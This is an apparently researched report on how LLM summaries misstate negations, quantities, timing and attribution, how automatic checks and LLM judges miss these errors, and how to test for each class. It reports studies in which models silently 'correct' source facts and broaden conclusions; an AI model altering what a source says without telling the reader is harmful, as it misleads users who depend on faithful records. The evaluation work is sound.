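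|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort) | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version) | Over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not listed | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not listed | 13.6% |

Error rates were higher for long and complex articles, which helps explain why most models did worse than before. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, received the same articles as the others and did almost as well as it had on the short documents, so something other than the articles must explain the difference between it and the other models.

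Vectara does not explain the gap. It may arise because reasoning models draw more conclusions of their own. The new prompt prohibits models from inferring anything, so HHEM could count even a sensible inference as a hallucination. Longer summaries could also raise a model's hallucination rate.

Reasoning itself may not be the cause. On the short documents, GPT-5 had a lower rate at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort (1.4% against 4.9%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same rate with extended thinking on as with it off (4.5% and 4.4%). Reasoning could still raise the rate on longer texts. Running the same model on the harder set with reasoning on and off would test this.

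The November results are a year old and do not cover the strongest current models. Liu's 2026 study tested no older models, so it cannot show how current models compare with them.

### Objections to an automatic scorer

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It ends its announcement of the harder test by offering customers HHEM and a hallucination corrector, and one of its own models was fifth in the August table. The scores may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily check them because the new articles are not public. Keeping the articles private does prevent developers from training models on them.

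HHEM can also make mistakes. Vectara trained it on public datasets from earlier summarization research, so it may misjudge newer models' writing or miss their subtler errors. It gives one score for the whole summary. A reversed denial and an invented place name each count as one hallucination, so the leaderboard can't show which kinds of error became rarer.

The benchmark FaithBench instead had human annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark errors in summaries by ten models. GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate and GPT-3.5 Turbo the second lowest, so here too an old model did better than several others. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, to avoid spending the annotators' time on obvious cases. The rates therefore don't show how often the models make errors in ordinary use.

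Staff at Vectara have since tried to combine human labels with automatic scoring. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, an LLM judge. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model writes an answer from documents found by software.) Before FaithJudge checks a new model's summary of an article, it is given the errors that people have already marked in other models' summaries of the same article. According to the paper, this substantially improves automatic evaluation.

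The method suits a leaderboard, where many models summarize the same articles, but it would be less useful to a hospital, which has no labeled summaries of a new patient's record. Stronger models may also make mistakes unlike any in the labeled examples. Vectara still used HHEM to score the harder test in November.

### Newer models that broaden conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found a distortion that was often more common in newer models. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a conclusion broader (the examples are illustrative):

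| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity disappears | "62% of patients slept better" | "Patients sleep better" |
| The past becomes the present | "The drug lowered blood pressure" | "The drug lowers blood pressure" |
| A finding becomes advice | "Patients on the drug had fewer strokes" | "Doctors should prescribe the drug" |

The first change was the most frequent, and it resembles a quantity error. The second resembles a temporal error because it presents a result from one past study as a lasting fact.

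The clearest comparison between generations comes from 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. With a simple request for a summary, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion was as follows:

| Family | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34; GPT-4 Turbo: 50 | ChatGPT-4o: 65; ChatGPT-4.5: 41 |
| Llama | Llama 2 70B: 51 | Llama 3.3 70B: 89 |
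| Claude | Claude 2: 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40 |

The Llama result is the most convincing because both models have 70 billion parameters and the researchers ran them with the same settings. For GPT and Claude, they tested older models through direct access and newer ones through the chat websites, whose settings are undisclosed. This could affect the comparison, since lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. But Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between results from the websites and those at a temperature of 0.7, so the change of access probably does not explain the whole increase. ChatGPT-4.5 did better than its two predecessors, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

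Five of the six models tested on the medical abstracts wrote overly broad conclusions more often when the prompt told them to avoid inaccuracies. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell, from 31 to 24.

Human experts did better than the models on the full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

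In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study's definition of overgeneralization covers any wording broader than the abstract's, even if most readers would draw the same conclusion from the paper. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, whereas readers often expect a summary to explain what the results mean. On this view, the study shows that models loosen the wording of abstracts, not that they exaggerate the evidence.

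Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this objection. They say broad conclusions can be justified, and they did not assess whether these were. But the objection is weaker for records of what people said and did. If a note records that a patient had chest pain in March, a summary that reads "She has chest pain" is wrong, however reasonable the inference might seem.

Grawitch also ran the study's prompts on the text of the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear. Newer models may have improved, but Grawitch acknowledges that one article is far too little evidence to tell.

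### Correcting what the source says

A model that has learned more facts can detect more errors in a source, and it may "correct" them without telling the reader. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, tested this by replacing names of people, places and other things in 1,000 Wikipedia passages with false ones. An altered passage might describe Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. Eight models summarized the altered passages, and the researchers counted a harmful correction when a summary contained the true name but not the false one.

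They report such corrections as a share of all the false names. But the summaries left out most of the names, so the last column gives the corrections as a share of only the cases in which the summary included the true name, the false name or both.

| Model | Corrected, of all false names | Corrected, of those the summary mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84% | 13% |
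| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.81% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% |

Within the Llama family and between the two versions of GPT-4o, the larger model made more corrections. The increase for Llama is steeper when counted per opportunity. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem grows with size, but o4-mini, which OpenAI sells as a small model, had the highest rate of all. Because o4-mini is a reasoning model, this result also counts against their suggestion that reasoning models are more resistant.

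The size of the effect depended on how the researchers chose the false names. The table's figures come from a method that slightly altered a name's numerical representation and took the closest single word. This could turn a full name into one odd word that looked like a mistake. When GPT-4o chose natural replacements instead, the models corrected only 1.5% to 3.5% of all false names, or about 5% to 14% of those they mentioned. The difference between the smallest and largest Llama models nearly disappeared, with the two correcting 1.52% and 1.86% of all false names.

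Some of the corrections may also have been copied from the passage itself. The study describes replacing the first appearance of a repeated name, which could have left the true name later in the passage. When Li's group excluded repeated names, GPT-4o's rate for names in the first quarter of a passage fell from 4.39% to 1.67%.

A model has less to correct in a clinic note than in an encyclopedia article, but it may still have learned what is normal. If a doctor mistakenly wrote "amlodipine 100 mg" and a summary changed it to the usual 10 mg, anyone using the summary to investigate an overdose would miss the cause. Li's group did not test this with medical or legal records.

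A short instruction to use only the given text, and not the model's own knowledge, roughly halved the number of corrections GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made to the source. Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction to avoid inaccuracies had no such benefit. The two studies measured different errors, but the wording may also matter, because a model could treat correcting the source as a way to avoid inaccuracies.

### Misreading a text while reasoning

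Larger models did better when they worked from a text without planted mistakes. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models answer questions about passages and explain their reasoning in steps. Annotators marked each step as faithful if the passage stated or logically implied it.

The five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 43.7% unfaithful steps, compared with 23.8% for the three with 27 to 35 billion. Commercial models were not always better, with rates of 30.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.1% for GPT-4o mini.

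These rates are much higher than a user would normally see, because the researchers kept the test difficult by choosing explanations on which three LLM judges had disagreed. They chose similar numbers from each model, so the figures compare the models on their hardest cases. Each model's figure is based on only about 200 steps. The models were also answering questions, which usually requires more deductions than summarizing.

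GRACE sorts errors into categories that partly match the four classes. "Confusion" covers facts attached to the wrong person or thing, and "contradiction" includes both reversed negations and wrong numbers. The averages by model size combine all the categories, so they can't show whether larger models improved equally in each category.

Training a model to give better answers can make its reasoning less faithful. Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with rewards only for correct answers. Its score on questions that required combining facts from several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Rewarding faithful steps as well raised faithfulness to 74.6 without reducing the gain in correct answers. When only correct answers were rewarded, faithfulness fell less in an 8-billion-parameter model and did not fall in a 4-billion-parameter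 one. An LLM judge gave the faithfulness scores, so small differences may not mean much.

Li's and Pham's results are compatible. A larger model may misread a text less often but also be more likely to replace what the text says with something it learned in training. If so, larger models should improve most on complicated texts with ordinary content, and least on texts that say something unusual.

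### What researchers have compared for each class

None of these studies counts the four classes of error separately in summaries by models of different sizes or generations. The closest evidence comes mostly from tasks other than summarization.

| Class | Compared across sizes, generations or reasoning settings | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Answers to negated questions. Size did not help in 2023, but larger Gemma 3 models did better in 2026. | How often summaries lose or reverse a denial |
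| Quantity | Conclusions that lose a quantity, which Peters and Chin-Yee counted together with two other changes. Newer models were often worse. | Wrong values and units, and correct numbers attached to the wrong thing |
| Temporal | Sorting US presidents from memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 made no mistakes when they reasoned for longer. | How often summaries reverse events or present a past state as current |
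| Attribution | Opinions presented as fact in answers about the news. The rate fell from 12% to 3% between two BBC tests with somewhat different methods. | How often summaries credit words or acts to the wrong person |

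## Whether automatic checks notice these errors

Finding reversed denials and events in the wrong order by hand is slow, so large comparisons of models usually rely on automatic checks, which may miss some kinds of error.

### How three checks process two errors

The faulty summary of Mrs. Hale's visit contained a negation error about chest pain and a timing error about her change of drug. Three common kinds of check would treat the two statements differently.

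An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Many of these models accept only short texts, so software often gives them one sentence of the record at a time. A claim-by-claim check uses a language model to split the summary into single claims, then looks for support for each. An LLM judge usually receives the whole record and the whole summary.

| Check | "Mrs. Hale has chest pain" | "Dr. Osei replaced lisinopril with amlodipine after the dizziness began" |
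|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, one record sentence at a time | The sentence "She denies chest pain and has not fainted" contradicts it, so the model should flag it. | The drug switch is in one sentence of the record and the dizziness in the next. Neither contradicts the statement by itself, so it may pass. |
| Claim-by-claim check | This is a single claim, and the record contradicts it. | There are three claims: the switch happened, the dizziness happened, and the switch came second. If the language model extracts only the first two, both are true and the error disappears. |
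| LLM judge | The judge can find the denial in the record. | The judge can find the error if it compares "March" with "April". |

An LLM judge has the best chance of finding the temporal error because it receives both dates, but it may not compare them. In *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2-chat missed most of the temporal errors.

### Why a false order can pass

The temporal error in Mrs. Hale's summary is at least contained in one sentence. In the forklift summary, every sentence was true and only their order misled, so a check that scores each sentence separately would miss the error. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a typical method for scoring long summaries:

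1. For each summary sentence *s*, software retrieves the *K* most similar sentences in the source, each with some of the text around it.
2. A metric *M*, such as an entailment model, scores *s* against each of these passages (*d*), and the software keeps the highest score.
3. The summary's score is the average over its *m* sentences.

score(s_j) = max over k of M(s_j, d_j,k)

summary score = [score(s_1) + score(s_2) + … + score(s_m)] / m

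The score is an average of the sentence scores, so reordering the sentences does not change it. Moving Mr. Dunn's brake report to the beginning of the forklift summary would correct the order but leave the score the same. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would not help, because it does not depend on order either. The Quantity Hallucination Index has a similar weakness, since it accepts two swapped doses when both numbers are in the record.

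### Early tests with planted errors

Researchers can test what a check detects by adding a known error to a good summary and seeing whether the score falls. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) added up to three errors to summaries of news articles and chats. They proposed that a good metric should have clear upper and lower bounds, fall as errors accumulate, respond to different types of error, work on different kinds of text and agree with human judgments.

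Several metrics failed to detect these errors reliably. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of the word sequences that two texts share, rose from 9.32 to 9.55 on BBC summaries after Gabriel and colleagues added three errors that did not involve names or other entities. In their example sentence about Scotland's renewable energy output, changing "increased" to "decreased" reverses the meaning but leaves the ROUGE-L score the same. FEQA, a question-answering metric, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three entity errors but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds.

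In *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers made one small change to a news summary so that it no longer agreed with the article. This produced 889 minimal pairs (two summaries that differ in one fact). One article valued a seized drug shipment at more than $105 million and also mentioned a separate seizure of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. The altered summary valued the first shipment at more than $250 million.

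The researchers labelled the error type in 693 of the pairs. Like Maynez and colleagues, they called an error intrinsic if the wrong information came from the article and extrinsic if it did not. The table shows how often five of the 12 metrics gave the faithful summary the higher score. The last column measures how well each metric separated faithful from unfaithful summaries without comparing the two in a pair (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

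| Metric | Basis of the score | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Separation without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary given the article | 92.3% | 93.3% | 0.60 |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 84.7% | 88.1% | 0.72 |
| SummaC | Entailment | 70.3% | 74.0% | 0.56 |
| FactCC | Entailment | 57.7% | 59.5% | 0.57 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 51.5% | 76.2% | 0.51 |

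All 12 metrics did worse on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones when they compared pairs of summaries. The gap was largest for metrics that count shared words, since an intrinsic error uses words already in the article, and small for the best metrics. When they scored summaries individually, three of the 12 separated intrinsic errors slightly better than extrinsic ones.

The last column matters more in practice, because a hospital has only one summary of a patient's record and no faithful version to compare it with. BARTScore scored the faithful summary higher in 92% of all 693 pairs, but its scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them well.

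BUMP has a category for a wrong time or place but none for two events in the wrong order, so it can't show whether these metrics detect that error. The metrics also predate LLM judges.

### Corrections and harmless rewording

A useful check should raise a summary's score when someone corrects an error and leave the score unchanged when someone only changes the wording. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six checks on both. For corrections, they used faulty summaries that people had fixed with minimal edits. For wording changes, they had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing their meaning.

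QuestEval's scores, which are based on questions and answers, did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. The other five metrics responded to the corrections, but four also gave higher scores when the researchers left the error in place and added an unrelated sentence copied from the source. These increases were often as large as those for real corrections. Averaging can produce this effect. If two of three sentences are right, the average is 0.67, and adding another correct sentence raises it to 0.75.

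Two of the checks, MiniCheck and UniEval, often gave lower scores when a rewording introduced negation without changing the meaning. One rewording changed "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to say that the author "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". Such a check could raise false alarms on clinical summaries, where a faithful writer may express the same denial in several ways.

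The sixth check was GPT-4o mini, prompted to act as a judge. It was the most reliable at telling corrections from harmless changes, and negated wording affected it only a little. But it sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, each with two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that was true but contradicted it. The judge scored the unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. Such a judge might occasionally approve a summary that "corrected" an unusual statement in a record without noting the change.

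In November 2025, Mujahid and colleagues repeated the rewording test on long documents, using six metrics and summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. UniEval failed on equivalent negations in all three collections. MiniCheck's scores changed very little under other kinds of rewording, but it still handled negation poorly, especially in the legal summaries. The version tested had 7 billion parameters and could read the full document, so neither its size nor the extra context solved the problem. AlignScore, another specialized model, also gave legal summaries lower scores when GPT-4o negated, paraphrased or shortened them.

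The long-document test included no LLM judge. It measured only how metric scores change when a summary is altered but keeps its meaning, so it can show false alarms but not how many real reversals a metric would miss.

### Checking radiology reports

Newer checks do much better on plain reversals. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written radiology reports with physicians' reports of the same examinations. In its main method, a small language model splits both reports into single findings. A model called Jev then estimates the probability that the other report supports, contradicts or does not address each finding. Checking in both directions can reveal omissions as well as false statements.

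The researchers wrote 131 test cases covering nine forms of negation, uncertainty and clinical details such as left and right. Jev chose the expected answer in 125 of them (95.4%). After reviewing the failures, the researchers corrected three labels and simplified a claim that had combined several findings, which raised the total to 129 (98.5%). The second figure may be slightly too high, because they made these changes after seeing Jev's answers and could easily have overlooked a wrong label that matched one of them.

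On the revised set, Jev answered all 22 cases of direct negation and all 16 cases of uncertainty correctly. One of its two failures was a double negation that few radiologists would write: "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion." Jev marked this as contradicting a report of a left effusion (fluid around the lung), although the two agree. The other failure involved a chest report containing the more realistic phrase "No acute osseous abnormality", meaning no new bone problem. Jev marked this as contradicting a claim about a broken thigh bone, which the report did not address.

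A larger test used single sentences with deliberate errors and a version of Jev that answered more questions about each one. At the standard threshold, this version flagged 91.9% of 1,398 false negations, 89.6% of changed measurements and 84.9% of changed severity grades. None of the 11 types of error in the test involved the order of events.

Jev was less successful at judging whole reports. The correlation between its scores and the number of errors that experts found was 0.57 in one collection and 0.40 in another. Counting the findings in both reports, without checking any of them, gave correlations of 0.29 and 0.26, because longer reports can contain more errors. Jev's scores were also a poor indicator of which type of error a report contained.

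*Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a harder task. A radiology report ends with an "impression", which summarizes the findings above it. The models had to detect contradictions between the two, such as "evidence of emphysema" in the findings and "no evidence of emphysema" in the impression, without being told which sentence to check. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B on reports in which GPT-4 had inserted errors, and compared it with GPT-4 without that training.

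| Error | Trained Llama: precision | Trained Llama: recall | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 87.3% | 68.8% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Left/right | 83.0% | 72.1% | 76.5% | 85.2% |
| Interval change | 91.3% | 63.6% | 65.6% | 63.6% |
| Transcription | 91.4% | 75.7% | 88.5% | 38.6% |

"Interval change" here covers any altered key detail, including measurements, so the row also includes errors that don't involve quantities. Llama missed nearly a third of the labeled negation errors, while Jev missed 8%. Jev's task was easier because it received one sentence at a time along with a correct report.

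The negation results also depend on labels that were often wrong. When two experts checked a sample of GPT-4's planted errors, they confirmed only 30 of 48 negation errors. In most of the others, the impression left out a finding without contradicting it. A model that correctly found no contradiction in such a report would have been marked wrong.

Sun and colleagues then ran both models on 55,339 real reports. In 606 of them, the two models detected the same type of error. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these 606 reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports and at least one confirmed it in 163, so they disagreed on 64. The review covered only flagged reports, so it does not show how many errors the models missed.

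### Human labels that overlook local errors

Researchers usually judge a check by how often it agrees with human labels, so errors in the labels can make a good check look bad. Most datasets label a whole summary as faithful or unfaithful, and under the usual definition one wrong sentence makes it unfaithful. But Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often label a summary faithful if most of it is right.

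Five LLM judges labeled each sentence separately, and each judge's labels were combined in two ways. One took the lowest label, so that a single bad sentence failed the summary, and the other took the average. If annotators had followed the strict definition and the judges were accurate enough, the lowest label should have matched the human labels better. Instead, the average matched better for all five judges in two of four collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

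This statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. HaluEval, one of the two collections with uniform results, assumes that the original news summaries are "faithful" and has no human verdicts on them. In the other, more than half of the sentences in a manually checked sample were fragments or too unclear to judge. In the remaining two collections, most of the differences were small.

The individual errors are more convincing. The researchers looked for summaries that were labeled faithful although all five judges had flagged the same sentence. They reviewed 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 (78%) were unfaithful. One summary kept the number six but changed what it counted, saying that Barcelona were six points clear when the article said their manager was six games away from winning the title.

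The Barcelona summary comes from a collection that labels a summary "faithful" only if every annotator gave it the highest rating for consistency. The annotators therefore probably overlooked the error rather than noticing and accepting it. Either way, scoring against that label would mark a check wrong for flagging "six points clear" and right for missing it.

Labeling single sentences does not fully solve the problem. In another collection, annotators accepted a sentence that cited Resolution 20-0386, although the source said 21-0386. In a third, annotators accepted a sentence saying that sales-tax collection "increased by 40%", when the source said it had reached 40%, up from 32% a year earlier. From each of these two collections, Zhang and colleagues inspected ten accepted sentences in which all five judges had flagged a part. They found real errors in nine of the 20.

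### Telling a judge what to look for

In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) tested whether listing types of error in a judge's prompt makes the judge more accurate. They told GPT-3.5 to consider each of five types step by step, including wrong participants, wrong times or places, and pronouns that refer to the wrong person. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this prompt with that of two simpler ones, where 50% is chance.

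| Summaries of | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning, no list | Step-by-step reasoning with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 60.0% | 56.2% | 69.0% |
| BBC articles | 69.4% | 66.2% | 72.2% |
| Dialogues | 66.9% | 61.6% | 62.8% |

The list helped on news but did worse than the plain question on dialogues. Step-by-step reasoning may have caused that drop, since reasoning with the list scored slightly higher than reasoning without it. GPT-4o reached 74.6% on dialogues with the list, but Xu and colleagues did not test that model without the list, so the improvement may come entirely from the stronger model. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, a list made little difference to newer judges.

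Even with the list, the judges were poor at identifying some types of error. On dialogues, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 60.4 for wrong participants and other entities, but only 18.2 for wrong times or places and 10.0 for pronouns that referred to the wrong thing. GPT-3.5 scored higher on the last two, with 28.2 and 21.9.

Splitting long summaries into windows of about 30 words and checking each one separately helped. On government reports, this raised the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.48. Checking single sentences was not reliably better, because a pronoun may refer to someone in an earlier sentence. However, a judge cannot detect that two events are in the wrong order if they fall in different windows.

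Xu and colleagues saw almost no further improvement when they added examples of each error to the prompt. In Sun's study, four examples lowered the trained Llama's F1 score for negation errors from 0.77 to 0.65 or less, depending on how the researchers chose the examples. FaithJudge may benefit more from its examples because they concern the same article as the summary being checked.

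## How to test for each kind of error

A hospital that wants to know how often a model reverses denials can't learn it from an overall error rate, or from an automatic check that may miss such errors. It can find out with a test that counts one class of error at a time:

1. Choose records that offer many chances for the error, such as emergency department notes for denials or hearing transcripts for attribution.
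2. Before any model summarizes them, have people mark every opportunity for the error, such as each denied symptom.
3. Have the model summarize the records with the prompt and length limit it will have in everyday use.
4. Label each opportunity as kept, omitted or misstated.
5. Report rates per opportunity, with a weight for the severity of each error.

The choice of records matters because ordinary text offers few chances to make some kinds of error. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) planted errors in chest X-ray reports and changed a measurement only if the report had one. Its method deliberately favored kinds of error that fewer reports allowed, but only 6% to 7% of the reports ended up with a wrong measurement.

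Records chosen this way are not typical, but a tester can use the error rate per opportunity to estimate how many errors to expect in summaries of ordinary notes. If a model reverses 1% of denials and an ordinary note has eight, summaries of 100 notes will contain about eight reversals. This assumes that the model handles denials equally well whether a record has few or many, which the tester should check on a few ordinary notes.

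People should mark the opportunities in the source record, not in a clinician's summary of it. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, had clinicians review 40 notes from one of these collections. They found unsupported statements in 32 and missing facts in all 40.

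### Labeling and reporting

Omissions and misstatements need separate labels because LLM judges tend to confuse them. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models to list the factual errors in summaries. The models often reported missing details as errors, although they were told to check only what the summary stated. The best model's F1 score was 0.67.

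People miss errors too. When the same researchers had a model suggest possible errors and then reviewed its suggestions, they found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labeled consistent. A tester could similarly have a model propose labels for people to confirm.

A list of opportunities also makes omissions easier to find. Fox's group tested eight versions of an LLM judge on pairs of clinical notes that differed in one fact. When the flawed note had an added or altered fact, the judges ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time. When it lacked a fact, they were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. A different method, which listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and 3% of the complete ones. That is much better than the eight judges did on single notes, but the method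 still missed three in four notes with an omission, so people should do this part of the labeling.

Suppose the records contain 400 denials, and a model keeps 240, omits 154 and reverses 6. It has reversed 1.5% of all the denials and 2.4% of the 246 it mentioned. The report should give both reversal rates and the omission rate, which is 38.5%.

To account for severity, a hospital might give one point to each minor reversal and ten points to each one that could change treatment. If two of the six reversals are serious, the model scores 24 points, or six per 100 denials. A model with six minor reversals would score 1.5 per 100. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the hospital should report the raw counts beside the scores.

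Severity graders need written definitions. In Fox's study, two models graded the same facts without definitions, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though that test also used different models and facts. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate sets of findings. They matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

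A tester who checks only the list of opportunities for error will miss invented statements, such as "denies fever" when nobody asked about fever. The tester has to count these separately, as a share of the statements in the summary.

### One test item for each class

The items below are fictional. Each wrong version uses only words or figures from the record, so searching for single terms would not reveal the error.

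| Class | What to mark | Record | Kept | Misstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Each denied finding | "Knees stiff, not swollen" | "Stiff knees, no swelling" | "Knees stiff and swollen" |
| Quantity | Each figure with its unit and what it measures | "Prednisolone 30 mg daily for 5 days, then 5 mg daily for 30 days" | "Prednisolone 30 mg daily for 5 days, then 5 mg daily for 30 days" | "Prednisolone 30 mg daily for 30 days" |
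| Temporal | Each pair of events whose order matters | "Ms. Ortiz resigned on Friday. She had learned of the audit on Thursday." | "Ms. Ortiz learned of the audit and then resigned" | "Ms. Ortiz resigned, then learned of the audit" |
| Attribution | Each claim with the person who made it | "Officer Lane: The driver told me the light was green." | "Lane said that the driver called the light green" | "Lane said that the light was green" |

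For temporal errors, a tester should mark only the pairs of events whose order would matter to a reader. Twenty events form 190 pairs, and a model will get most of them right, so counting them all would make the error rate look tiny. Suppose the source says that Ms. Ortiz learned of the audit and then resigned. If the summary mentions the resignation but not the audit, the order counts as omitted. If it reads "Ms. Ortiz resigned. She learned of the audit," the order counts as misstated, as in the forklift summary.

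### How many opportunities a test needs

If a model makes an error at a fraction *p* of opportunities, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* opportunities is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be 0.05 or less, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, a test needs 59 opportunities for that error if the error rate is 5%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Ontario compared AI scribes using two simulated consultations, which could not have contained nearly enough denials to reveal a 1% reversal rate.

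By the same formula, a model that summarizes 299 denials without an error probably has a true error rate below 1%, though the rate may not be zero. Comparing models takes far more data. A tester needs about 2,300 opportunities for error per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%.

Errors in the same record are often correlated, since a model that merges a list of denials badly may reverse several at once. A common adjustment is to multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of opportunities per record and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten denials per note and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of opportunities rises from 299 to about 570. For the same reason, Fox's group calculated their margins of error by resampling whole consultations rather than single facts.

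### Why an imperfect judge misleads

Labeling thousands of opportunities by hand is expensive, so testers will want to use an LLM judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct items that it passes. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 items are wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
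|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 6.3% of the items, three times the true error rate, and only 14 of its 63 flags (22%) are real errors. Even if a better model made half as many errors, the judge would still flag about 5.7% of the items.

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

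In this example, the formula gives (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.013 / 0.65 = 0.02, which is the true error rate of 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the formula for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and add a confidence interval. They estimate the rate of correct answers instead of errors, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in their version.

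The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that sensitivity and specificity do not add up to exactly 1. When they do, the judge flags wrong and correct items at the same rate, so its flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

When errors are rare, the formula is unreliable even with a fairly good judge. A tester has to estimate specificity from items that people have labeled, and with 500 correct items, an estimate of 0.95 has a margin of error of about two percentage points. In the example, a specificity of 0.97 would give a corrected error rate of 4.9%, and 0.93 would give −1.1%, which is impossible. Nearly all the uncertainty here comes from the specificity estimate, so most of the human labeling should go to correct items. In one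 of Lee's examples, about 200 labeled items narrow the interval to ten percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate of 2%.

The correction can also fail if a tester measures the judge's accuracy on one model's output and applies it to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers by Qwen2.5 but only 1.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Fiedler also reports a case in which using one set of accuracy figures for two models made the corrected result confidently favor the wrong one. Lee's group show that the correction can still work when the data changes, but only if the judge's accuracy depends only on whether an answer is correct.

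*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs to measure how well GPT-5.4 recognized similar points in peer reviews, then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs on the assumption that its accuracy was constant.

A judge can detect errors more accurately when asked narrower questions. Gupta's group, at the medical software company Suki AI, put text in the wrong section of clinical notes, such as a treatment plan in the patient's history. One broad question about misplaced text caught every planted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. Separate questions about each pair of sections raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 1.30 to 1.72. Part of this gain of 0.42 came from more careful prompts, since it fell to between 0.19 and 0.26 when the researchers put equal effort into both versions. Separate questions may also help detect errors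 in negation, quantities, time order and attribution, but the study did not test these.
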